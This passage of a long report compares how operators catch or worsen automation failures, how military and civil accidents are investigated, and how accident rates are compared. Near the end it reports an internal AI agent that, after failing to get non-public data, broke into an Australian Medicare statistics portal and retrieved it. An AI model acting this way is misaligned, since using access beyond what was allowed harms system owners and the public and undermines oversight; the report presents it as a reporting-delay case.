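| Lohatla, 2007 | Accident | No real chance | The burst lasted about two seconds at most. |
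| Gettysburg, 2024 | Accident | Caused | The crew fired at returning jets. |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Near miss | Made it worse | Many firms stopped trading, which left some shares almost without buyers. |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Accident | Made it worse | Technicians removed the new code from the servers where it worked. |
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Near miss | Caught | A third pilot recognised the problem. |
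| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Accident | No real chance (disputed) | Nobody had told the pilots that MCAS existed. |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 2019 | Accident | Made it worse (disputed) | The pilots cut power to the trim motor but apparently restored it. |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Near miss | Caused | A trader typed a value into the wrong box and dismissed the warnings. |
| JetBlue A320, 2025 | Accident | Caught | The pilots regained control before anyone died. |

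The JetBlue flight counts as an accident because passengers went to hospital. Citigroup's mistake counts as a near miss because losing $48 million did not cripple the bank. The table excludes the Chinook crash, whose cause nobody has established, and accidents in which automation played no known part. Lohatla should probably be excluded too, but removing it would not change the number of catches.

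| | Caught | Caused | Made it worse | No real chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Near misses | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **All cases** | **5** | **5** | **3** | **4** |
| Military cases | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Civilian cases | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In the accidents alone, operators contributed to the harm six times and caught the failure once. With near misses included, they contributed eight times and caught the failure five times. Some entries are debatable. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado arguably had no real chance to catch the error, since their equipment gave no sign that the target was friendly. The first Lion Air crew survived the same fault that killed the second, so the second crew may have had more of a chance than the table indicates.

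The two sectors look similar. Operators did harm in four cases in each sector, and they caught the failure in three military cases and two civilian ones. These numbers are too small to rank the sectors, and they depend on which events people chose to record. If each of the 147 conferences that US officers held about possible missile threats in 1979 and early 1980 counted as a catch, those catches would outnumber all the other entries by more than ten to one.

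### The flights nobody investigates

In civil aviation, accident statistics cite the flight crew as a causal factor in more than 60 percent of fatal accidents involving large transport aircraft, according to Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, who studied pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator. But they add that there is little or no data on how many accidents crews prevent.

*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a 2019 NASA report by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, compares the study of accidents with a problem from the Second World War. Planners wanted to add armour to bombers where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to protect the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. Accident investigators have the opposite problem, because they see mostly the failures.

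Few people examine the data from successful flights. Flight recorders run on every flight, but airlines often analyse only flights that exceed a safety limit. Pilots and controllers told NASA researchers that they seldom report handling a routine disturbance well, because they consider it part of the job.

Ignoring normal flights can also make ordinary behaviour look like a cause of accidents. The NASA report cites a study of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, in which only 12.4 percent stayed fully within the published height and course limits for their arrival. An investigator who finds that a crashed aircraft strayed outside such limits has found something that is also true of most safe flights.

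Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, used a thought experiment to estimate how much the accident record leaves out:

1. Between 2007 and 2016, the world's airline jets made 244 million departures and had 388 accidents.
2. If human error played a part in 80 percent of the accidents, it contributed to about 310.
3. The other 243,999,612 flights ended without an accident. If crews managed a malfunction on 20 percent of them, they did so about 48.8 million times.
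4. Dividing 48.8 million by 310 gives about 157,000 managed malfunctions for every accident involving human error.

The 20 percent figure comes from a 2013 report by a working group of the FAA and the aviation industry. The group also found that only one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had planned, and that almost 60 percent met adverse weather. It concluded that aviation relies on pilots to reduce risk, though it listed the handling of malfunctions among the areas that needed improvement.

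Most of these malfunctions would not have destroyed the aircraft, so the figure of 157,000 is not a count of accidents prevented. It is more useful as a break-even point. Crews prevented more accidents than they contributed to if more than 1 in 157,000 of the malfunctions would have ended in an accident without them. If 1 in 1,000 would have, crews prevented about 48,800 accidents, or 157 for each one involving human error. Because the break-even point is so low, airline crews almost certainly prevent far more accidents than they cause. But the calculation compares crews with nobody at the controls, so it cannot show whether better automation would handle malfunctions more safely.

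Nobody appears to have published a similar count for air-defence crews. A Patriot crew that correctly ignores a false missile alert leaves even less of a record than a pilot who deals with a faulty pump. The Raytheon employee's shout of "Don't shoot!" became public because a television reporter was with the battery.

Researchers can recover some of the missing successes. The NASA team ran a learning algorithm on 1,000 flights, half of which were too fast at 1,000 feet on approach, to learn which patterns came before the excess speed. The team then looked for those patterns in the other flights and found cases in which the pilots had slowed down or reduced their descent in time.

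### What experiments show about automation bias

Accident histories cannot show how often people accept a machine's mistake, so researchers measure it in experiments, where they control when the machine is wrong. Research on automation bias goes back to 1990s work by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Mosier and Skitka described people as using automated aids in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing".

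Researchers distinguish errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which they act on a wrong output. The Patriot crews made errors of commission, while one of Citigroup's monitoring teams made an error of omission after its software filtered out most alerts.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task much like a Patriot crew's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice that was randomly right or wrong and supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer.

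People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among people with somewhat more, then fell to 16 percent among those with the most. People who were more skilled at the task also switched less often. Those who got every practice round right switched 18 percent of the time, while those who got every round wrong switched over 25 percent of the time. These rates measure reliance on the AI rather than bias, since switching is sensible when the advice is right.

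In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only trials in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these trials and the public in 9.0 percent, counting trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice an estimated 8 percent of the time and the public 18 percent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

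The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust a much more common error than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. The cadets played 1,180 of the easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 percent of them, or roughly 519, which is close to the 516 trials analyzed. The 45 percent therefore seems to include people who had no reason to change their first answer because it was already right.

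The cadets' result is encouraging for an army whose Patriot crews once trusted their computers too much, but it does not prove that training made the difference. The cadets were already better at recognising the aircraft, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. They were also answering a questionnaire for a little course credit, and apparently did not have to respond to an incoming missile.

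Many more studies have tested whether a person and a machine together do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23. A difference of about 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium.

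The result depended on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on their performance by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced its performance by 0.54. One set of experiments shows the pattern clearly:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

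The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a similar pattern for generative AI in 420 newer papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples, but the agreement with the earlier study makes a large error less likely.

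These studies imply that a human supervisor is most useful when they know something the machine does not. However, average accuracy does not fully measure a supervisor's value. A missile-warning officer who sometimes wrongly doubted the computer could still be worth having if they prevented one nuclear launch, although doubting a real attack would also be very harmful.

### Who absorbs the blame

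The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the people nearest an automated system often take the blame for failures they could barely control. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers.

Several of the cases fit her argument. Boeing relied on pilots as the backup for a system it had not told them about. A US Army board recommended reprimanding a Patriot officer who, in Hawley's view, had acted as the Army taught. Holbrook and colleagues make the related point that if investigators study only failures, the improvisation that poor design forces on operators looks like the hazard.

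Some crews made avoidable mistakes. The air-defence officer on Vincennes had the correct altitude on his own console and did not look at it. But operators are not always blamed. The Navy punished nobody aboard Vincennes, and Knight's failure became known as a software bug even though the firm's staff had made it worse.

Operators and designers can both be at fault, because a manufacturer shares responsibility for preventing misuse it can foresee. Kahn and colleagues' 2024 study of automation bias cites a US government investigation of Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system. Investigators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" apparently played a role, and concluded that the design did too little to keep drivers engaged.

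One way to divide responsibility is to ask what other competent people would have done with the same information. Three crews faced a false MCAS activation and none responded as Boeing had assumed, which suggests the design was at fault. Patriot crews kept shooting down simulated friendly aircraft in the 2006 test, which suggests the fault lay with the system and its training rather than the soldiers of 2003. But David Carlson, watching the airliner from USS Sides, correctly judged it no threat, so Elish's argument explains the Patriot and Lion Air accidents better than it explains Vincennes.

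### What separated catches from failures

Independent information made the clearest difference to whether operators caught errors. The officers who dismissed the US missile warnings could see what the sensors had detected without relying on the faulty computers. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such second source. Knight's staff could see a growing position but not which system was producing it. The third pilot in the Lion Air cockpit had no extra instruments, but he was free to watch while his colleagues struggled with the controls. The Vincennes crew had independent information but did not consult it, so it did not help them.

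Operators needed time to catch errors, but time alone was not enough. Nobody could have intervened at Lohatla, and the Patriot and Aegis crews had far less time than the missile-warning officers. Knight's staff had 45 minutes, but they spent part of that time spreading the fault to seven more servers.

Almost every operator had formal authority to override the automation. Patriot crews could hold their fire, pilots could switch off the trim motor, and Knight could disconnect its router. But not every organisation had prepared its operators to use that authority. The Army had taught its Patriot crews to fire early, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect.

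Practice helped operators catch errors when it included cases where the machine was wrong. US warning officers had dismissed false alarms for years, whereas Patriot crews had mostly trained on drills that went to plan. People get less of this experience with highly reliable equipment. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

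Pilots can lose practice in the same way. In 2009, ice on an Air France airliner over the Atlantic disrupted its speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and it crashed. Kahn and colleagues report that a flurry of alerts made the situation very hard to recognise, and that critics also suspected that years of automated flying had eroded pilots' skills.

These conditions varied more with the task than with the sector. Missile-warning officers and air-defence crews were both military, but the officers had all these advantages and the crews often had few. Airline pilots train regularly in simulators, but this could not prepare them for a system missing from their manual. Traders could stop with the least risk to life, but Knight had prepared its staff to do so less thoroughly than the Navy prepares junior sailors to stop work on a carrier's deck.

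## Who investigates accidents, and who gets to read the findings

After a first failure, pilots and gun crews can prepare for the fault only if they learn about it, which depends on who investigates and who may read the findings. In civil aviation, an outside body investigates and publishes its findings. The US armed forces usually investigate their own serious aircraft accidents twice and keep one report secret.

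### Civil aviation's public investigations

The international rules for investigating civil aviation accidents are in Annex 13 to the 1944 convention that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The country where an accident happens leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed or built the aircraft can send representatives. American investigators could therefore take part in Ethiopia's investigation of the second 737 MAX crash and publicly dispute its conclusions. Investigators must be independent, and their only purpose is to prevent accidents, not assign blame. They should publish a final report within twelve months if possible, as Wood (2026) notes in *NTSB Final Report*. The convention excludes military aircraft, so air forces don't have to follow these rules.

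The US Congress founded the NTSB in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. In 1975, Congress made the board fully independent so that investigators could criticise the department freely. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. It publishes its assessment of each reply to its recommendations.

A US Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport on 29 January 2025, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB urgently asked the FAA to close part of a helicopter route whenever aircraft were using the runway whose approach the route crossed. Three days later the FAA removed that part of the route from its charts, and the board marked the recommendation "Closed—Exceeds Recommended Action". *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the board chair's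 testimony to Congress, includes the board's full analysis.

The FAA can also refuse the NTSB's recommendations. After two sightseeing aircraft collided in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to make air-tour operators in busy areas carry equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. In November 2024 the FAA replied that its existing rules were adequate. After the Washington collision, the board asked again, this time for a requirement covering nearly all aircraft in busy airspace.

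Accident investigations usually begin after someone has died, so civil aviation also collects reports of near misses. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning other airlines.

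Since the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to send safety reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and passes on the warnings. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA agrees not to fine the pilot or suspend their licence, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident or the pilot has another recent violation on record.

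### Two investigations of the same military accident

The US military model also protects people who admit mistakes, but in a different way. It separates the search for causes from the search for blame:

- **The safety investigation** tries to find the cause quickly so that the service can prevent a repeat. Investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use their statements to punish anyone. Safety privilege covers these statements and also the investigators' analysis, conclusions and recommendations.
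- **The legal investigation** takes its own testimony, which can support discipline or claims for compensation. The service usually releases this report with redactions. The Navy's public report on USS Gettysburg was of this kind.

The second team gets factual evidence from the first, such as flight data, but not the privileged material.

Supporters of privilege argue that a mechanic who skipped a step will admit it only if the admission stays confidential. Secrecy also has a purpose in war, because a full account of why a missile battery failed could show an enemy how to defeat it. The US Supreme Court upheld the privilege in 1984, in a case about an Air Force pilot who was severely injured while ejecting. The pilot sued the makers of the ejection equipment, and the court let the Air Force refuse their request for the confidential statements that he and an airman who maintained his parachute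 had given.

When a military service publishes one accident report and keeps another secret, outsiders never see what may be the best-informed explanation of the accident. The public report may rely on less candid testimony, and outsiders cannot check whether the two reports agree or whether the service carried out the secret report's recommendations.

Secrecy is much easier to justify for testimony and tactics than for conclusions. A military service could keep a mechanic's statement confidential and still publish the finding that mechanics were skipping a step, much as NASA publishes lessons from Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) reports without names. This would work for many findings about design, maintenance and training, though not always, since readers could easily guess which member of a two-person crew had admitted an error.

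Independent investigators do not always get candid answers. Homendy reports that some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and that one safety specialist would not speak to the NTSB until her retirement was final.

### What reviews of the US military found

In 2019 Congress set up the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety to find out why military aircraft kept crashing outside combat. The commission examined more than 6,000 mishaps from 2013 to 2018, which had killed 198 people and destroyed 157 aircraft. Its *Report to the President and the Congress of the United States* (2020) describes how the services investigated their worst accidents thoroughly but struggled as a group to learn from the results. Each service recorded mishaps differently, and a reader might have to combine three documents to understand one Army mishap.

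The records were worst for minor mishaps. Investigators are supposed to label human errors with standard codes so that analysts can look for patterns. About seven in ten reports on Class A mishaps, the most serious, used at least one code, compared with three in ten for the less serious Class C. Yet the services' safety officials said that Class C mishaps might be the best warning of worse ones, and that the same mishaps recurred year after year.

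The Pentagon created a council in 2003 to oversee safety across the services. It was supposed to meet every three months but did not meet between fiscal year 2010 and July 2018. The commission contrasted this with the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies look for hazards in shared data before anyone is hurt.

The commission judged the services' safety centres "best positioned to investigate their aviation mishaps" and did not propose a military version of the NTSB. It recommended a Joint Safety Council, made up mainly of the services' own safety chiefs, to set common standards. In December 2021, Congress ordered the Pentagon to establish the council, according to Defense One (2022). The council first met on 26 August, FlightGlobal reported.

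Keeping investigations inside the services makes practical sense, because their investigators know the weapons and can reach a crash in a war zone. But the commission's own evidence weakens its case. Researchers working for Congress complained about the incompatible records as early as 2003, and the same safety centres still had not solved the problem 17 years later.

The V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, became a test of whether the services had improved. The Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force all fly it. It has had four fatal accidents since 2022, which killed 20 service members, according to GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025). GAO blamed most Osprey accidents on part failures and human error rather than automation, but its findings about how the services learn from accidents apply to any system. It found that nobody was clearly responsible for making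 sure known risks were dealt with. Marine Corps Times' *GAO* (2025) adds that the three services did not routinely share accident reports, emergency procedures or data on common parts, and that some known problems had gone unsolved for at least a decade. Their crews did not meet regularly either, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025).

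The Navy reached similar conclusions in a review it began in September 2023 and released in December 2025, the same month as GAO's report. The headline of the Associated Press article *Navy investigation finds Osprey safety issues were allowed to grow for years* (2025) summarizes the Navy's main finding. GAO later testified that officials had begun correcting the shared maintenance data but had not confirmed that the work was complete.

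Safety privilege can't explain much of this, because it is meant to keep reports from outsiders and from disciplinary use, not from another service that flies the same aircraft. The Osprey programme mainly lacked someone with the duty to circulate warnings and act on them. Secrecy may still have made it easier to delay. If the services had been required to publish the status of each safety recommendation, as the NTSB does, Congress could have seen years earlier which risks were unresolved.

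### Thousands of close encounters near Washington

The NTSB's investigation of the Washington collision, which automation did not cause, is good evidence of what happens when military and civilian organisations each hold part of the data. Several systems had recorded how often helicopters and airliners came close near the airport. The figures below come from Homendy and from Price's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), the NTSB's presentation on safety data.

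| Source | What it recorded near the airport |
|---|---|
| Voluntary reports by pilots and controllers | More than 18 close calls a year |
| Airliners' collision-avoidance systems | About 15 urgent instructions a month to climb or descend |
| FAA radar data for two helicopter routes | 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet |
| FAA system for detecting risky traffic | 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile and 400 feet of height |
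| Army safety system | No near misses |

The last FAA figure corresponds to the 15,214 encounters between October 2021 and December 2024 that FlightGlobal reported in March 2025. Voluntary reporting missed most of the dangerous encounters. Those two routes alone had about 67 encounters within 500 feet each year, so even if every voluntary report concerned one of them, people reported only about a quarter.

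The Army had no record of how often its helicopters flew too high because it did not monitor their flight data. According to Price, 49 percent of helicopters on the route involved in the collision exceeded the route's altitude limits at least once. The Army also took no part in the data-sharing programme that the FAA runs with airlines, and it had not asked the FAA for data.

Airlines and helicopter operators also lacked some safety information. The airline whose jet was hit belonged to the sharing programme but could not see the FAA's measurements of how close aircraft had come to each other. When a helicopter set off an airliner's collision-avoidance system, nobody usually told the helicopter's operator. One operator that did find out changed its procedures. An Army representative told the NTSB that such information would have been valuable.

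Better sharing might therefore have helped, but the FAA already had most of the data and did not act on it. Its detection system produced 874 reports of possible risks around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classed none of them as a near collision, partly because they mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of the airport's controllers proposed moving or removing the route, but FAA managers did not adopt the idea. The controllers then asked for warnings on the charts at dangerous "hotspots", and the FAA refused because it used that term only for ground traffic.

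The NTSB's finding of probable cause included the FAA's failure to review the available data and to act on recommendations. The FAA both runs and regulates air traffic control, so it had some of the same conflict of interest as a defence ministry that certifies its own aircraft. It left the route in place for more than a decade after a near miss, and removed it 44 days after 67 people died.

The NTSB examined the Army and the FAA together, criticised both and published nearly 400 pages about a year after the collision, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*. A military investigator would have found this difficult. The NTSB recommended, among other things, that the FAA define a close encounter objectively and put every such encounter in a public database.

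### Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands

Some countries have moved military investigations closer to the civil model. In 2015 Britain created the Defence Safety Authority, which brought together the Military Aviation Authority and the armed forces' accident investigators. The authority is still part of the Ministry of Defence, but its head can order an inquiry without asking the service involved, and it normally publishes the report with redactions. In 2023, for example, it published an inquiry into an F-35 that fell into the sea while taking off from HMS Queen Elizabeth, and attributed the loss to a cover left in an engine intake. This is far more open than South Africa's handling of the Lohatla accident, on which the full report has never been published.

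Sweden goes further and has one civilian authority investigate both civil and military accidents. It investigated when a Norwegian military transport aircraft flew into Sweden's highest mountain during an exercise in 2012, killing all five people on board. In its public 2013 report, the authority criticised both the Norwegian air force and Swedish air traffic control. Investigators in a purely military inquiry would have had less reason to examine the controllers.

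The Dutch defence ministry and the Dutch Safety Board, an independent public body, disagreed about the cause of a fatal mortar accident that did not involve automation. On 6 July 2016 a shell exploded in its tube during a Dutch exercise near Kidal in Mali, killing two soldiers and badly injuring a third. The ministry's internal commission blamed a manufacturing error. The Board concluded that moisture and heat had formed copper azide in the shell's fuze. This compound is so sensitive that the shock of launching set it off.

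The Board's explanation was worse for the ministry because it raised questions about how the armed forces had bought and stored the shells. Gulf News' *Dutch defence minister resigns over soldier deaths in Mali* reports that the ministry had skipped its own checks when it bought the shells in 2006. The minister announced that she and the head of the armed forces would resign.

The ministry's ammunition specialists kept disputing the cause. In 2019 they suggested that the Board had examined fragments of a different shell. Prosecutors asked a British expert to compare the two explanations, who rated the Board's as more than 90 percent reliable and the ministry's as less than 1 percent. The prosecutors did not publish this assessment or give it to the ministry. The Board learned of the new criminal investigation only in October 2021, from a radio programme.

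It then reopened the case and confirmed its original finding. Its second report, Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid's *Mortierongeval Mali 2016* (2022), also describes evidence that the Board should have received years earlier:

- In 2018 defence staff had dismantled 1,138 leftover shells. Of the 270 from the same batch as the one that exploded, 247 had oxidation on a part of the fuze. The ministry's report included the measurements from this work but not the oxidation.
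- The ministry had said that the storage temperature never exceeded 50°C. The thermometer it used could not measure anything higher, and the official in charge of the ammunition had written in September 2016 that temperatures were well over 60°C.

Without an independent board, the ministry's explanation would probably have stood, and other crews might have fired corroded shells, believing that only a few shells had a manufacturing error. But the Board had no guaranteed access to the evidence, since it relied on military police to collect the fragments and on the ministry to volunteer its test results.

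The Dutch also separated cause from blame while making the cause public. The Board does not consider guilt. The *Eindrapport* of a separate body, the Commissie van onderzoek mortierongeval Mali, examined whether individuals had been negligent.

### Markets have no accident investigator

Financial markets have no permanent equivalent of the NTSB. Regulators wrote the official account of the flash crash, although their own rules were part of the problem. The SEC wrote its order on Knight Capital to establish that the firm had broken the rules.

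Financial regulators' enforcement documents can contain excellent technical detail, but a firm that expects a fine has good reason to say as little as possible. Enforcement is also slow. Regulators published their findings on Citigroup's mistaken order two years after it happened, so until then another bank missing the same limit could not have learned about the problem from them. The economist Andrew Lo has argued for a financial investigator modelled on the NTSB.

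### Duties to report AI failures in late 2026

Until recently, developers of AI systems had no general duty to report failures. The European Union's AI Act now requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code that accompanies the Act suggests reporting serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. The Act also sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, for systems it classes as high-risk, such as safety components of power grids, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems.

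The EU AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army's targeting software causes an attack on the wrong people, the Act does not require the army to tell anyone, and in most countries the army would investigate itself.

Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI models has required developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it kills or injures someone. The reports are confidential, and the office is due to publish anonymised summaries from 2027. Like ASRS, this system protects the source, but its definition leaves out most near misses, which ASRS was designed to collect.

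A breach in Australia showed how long a company can take without a clear deadline. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, so the breach was probably a near miss. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from official emails and text messages:

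| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 |
| From that record to an email to the Australian agency | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

The first delay is partly understandable, because OpenAI found the breach only while reviewing billions of past runs by its agents. The second is much harder to defend, since the company knew about a hole in a government system and took about a month to tell the owner. It then wrote to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI to*).

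California's 15-day limit would probably not have helped, because the breach injured nobody. Australia's government plans its own AI safety law for 2027. In the meantime, the public knows the timeline because a senator asked for the correspondence and a minister released almost 100 pages of it.

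## Why accident rates in the two sectors are hard to compare

Even if both sectors published every accident, the totals would not show which was safer. Comparing their safety requires a rate, which is the number of accidents divided by exposure, or how much the systems were used. Armed forces and airlines differ in which events they count and how they measure exposure. The US armed forces measure it in flight hours and airlines in flights, and neither unit suits a missile battery that may wait for weeks without firing.

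### Patriot in 2003: 18 percent or 5 in 100,000

US Patriot crews fired at 11 targets in the 2003 war, according to Hawley. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of engagements were fratricides. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down only about 5 aircraft per 100,000 sorties.

Both figures are correct. The 18 percent is the share of Patriot engagements that were aimed at friendly aircraft, which matters to a commander deciding whether to let crews fire. The lower figure is closer to a pilot's risk on each flight, but many flights never came near a Patriot, so the risk was higher for pilots whose flights did.

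The accident rate also depends on how sightings and accidents are counted. The Defense Science Board noted that with 60 Patriot batteries deployed, the possible sightings of friendly aircraft were "in the millions". If every sortie had passed every battery, there would have been 2.46 million sightings and less than one shootdown per million. The Board also counted three fratricides instead of two, because it included the American F-16 that fired at a Patriot radar.

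Two events are also too few to fix a rate precisely. A 95 percent interval gives the range of underlying rates that would be reasonably compatible with the count. Suppose that shootdowns happen independently and at a steady rate, and that μ is the average number to expect in 41,000 sorties. Then:

Chance of two or fewer = e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2)

The chance of two or fewer shootdowns falls to 2.5 percent when the expected number is 7.22, and the chance of two or more falls to 2.5 percent when the expected number is 0.242. Dividing both expected numbers by 41,000 sorties gives an interval of about 0.6 to 18 shootdowns per 100,000 sorties, so the upper end is about thirty times the lower. The real uncertainty is larger because the two shootdowns had some causes in common and crews changed their procedures after the first.

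### Two crashes of the 737 MAX

The MAX entered service in May 2017. Its fleet grew to about 240 aircraft by the Lion Air crash and 387 by the Ethiopian one. If deliveries were steady in each period, that amounts to roughly 285 aircraft-years. If each aircraft averaged five flights a day, the fleet made about 500,000 flights before it was grounded.

| Rate | Accidents | Exposure | Result | 95 percent interval |
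|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, per engagement | 2 | 11 | 18% | 2% to 52% |
| 737 MAX, per flight with a false MCAS activation | 2 | 3 | 67% | 9% to 99% |
| Patriot, per friendly sortie | 2 | 41,000 | 4.9 per 100,000 | 0.6 to 18 |
| 737 MAX, per flight | 2 | About 500,000 | 0.4 per 100,000 | 0.05 to 1.4 |

Patriot was about twelve times as dangerous as the MAX per flight, but the MAX looks worse counting only the times the automation acted. Advocates for either sector could therefore cite an accurate rate that favours their side. The rates per action are also hard to compare, because most of Patriot's engagements were against real missiles, while all three MCAS activations were mistakes.

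It is fairer to compare the MAX with other airliners. Airlines had one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights from 2012 to 2016, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. An aircraft model with that rate would have about a 1 percent chance of two or more fatal accidents in its first 500,000 flights. This is strong evidence that the MAX was worse than average, though slightly weaker than it looks, because people calculate such odds only for models that have crashed.

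After the Lion Air crash alone, the same calculation would have been nearly useless. The MAX had made about 300,000 flights, and an average model would have had about a 9 percent chance of at least one fatal accident in that many flights. The flight data were better evidence of a defect, and a regulator relying on the accident rate instead would have had to wait for more accidents before the evidence was convincing.

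### Systems with no accidents yet

A system that has never had an accident could still have a high true accident rate. If the chance of an accident is *p* on each use, the chance of *n* uses without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives *p* close to 3/*n*. After *n* uses without an accident, one can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3 in *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

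Before the Lion Air crash, the Boeing 737 MAX had made roughly 300,000 flights without a fatal accident. That record showed only that its fatal accident rate was probably below 1 in 100,000 flights, a limit more than twice the rate it turned out to have.

The rule is less accurate for small numbers, but the exact formula is easy to use for them. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a "substantial success" because eight of its nine engagements of ballistic missiles had succeeded and the ninth probably had. Even nine successes out of nine would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 percent.

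Certifiers cannot confirm from a fleet's service record that it meets the usual certification limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, because that would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would need 156 years to fly that many. Certifiers therefore have to rely on analysis, so unsupported assumptions, such as the four seconds Boeing allowed for pilots to react, are especially harmful.

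### Mishaps per hour and accidents per flight

The main published statistics cover aviation as a whole. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* compiled the US armed forces' counts of Class A mishaps. IATA and ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, each publish their own count of accidents among the world's airlines.

| | US armed forces | IATA | ICAO |
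|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents in 2024 | 54 | 54 | 95 |
| Accidents in 2025 | 39 | 51 | 85 |
| Usual unit of exposure | 100,000 flight hours | 1 million flights | 1 million departures |
| What counts | Death, permanent total disability, a destroyed aircraft or $2.5 million in costs | Death, a destroyed aircraft, or major damage above $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's value, whichever is lower | Death, serious injury or serious damage |
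| Flights covered | All military flying, plus aviation mishaps on the ground | Commercial flights, including charters | Scheduled commercial flights |

For 2025, IATA reports 1.32 accidents per million flights and ICAO reports 2.2. ICAO counted two-thirds more accidents than IATA but only four fatal ones, while IATA counted eight. Both are civilian bodies covering much the same flights, so counting rules alone could produce a difference this large between a civilian and a military rate. The military figures are also for fiscal years, which end in September.

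In 2025, the US armed forces had three-quarters as many serious accidents as IATA counted for all the world's airlines, which made 38.7 million flights. The armed forces fly far less, so their accident rate must be many times higher. But they also land on ships, refuel in mid-air and train at low level in the dark, and accident rates alone don't show how much of the difference is due to the danger of this work and how much to the quality of oversight.

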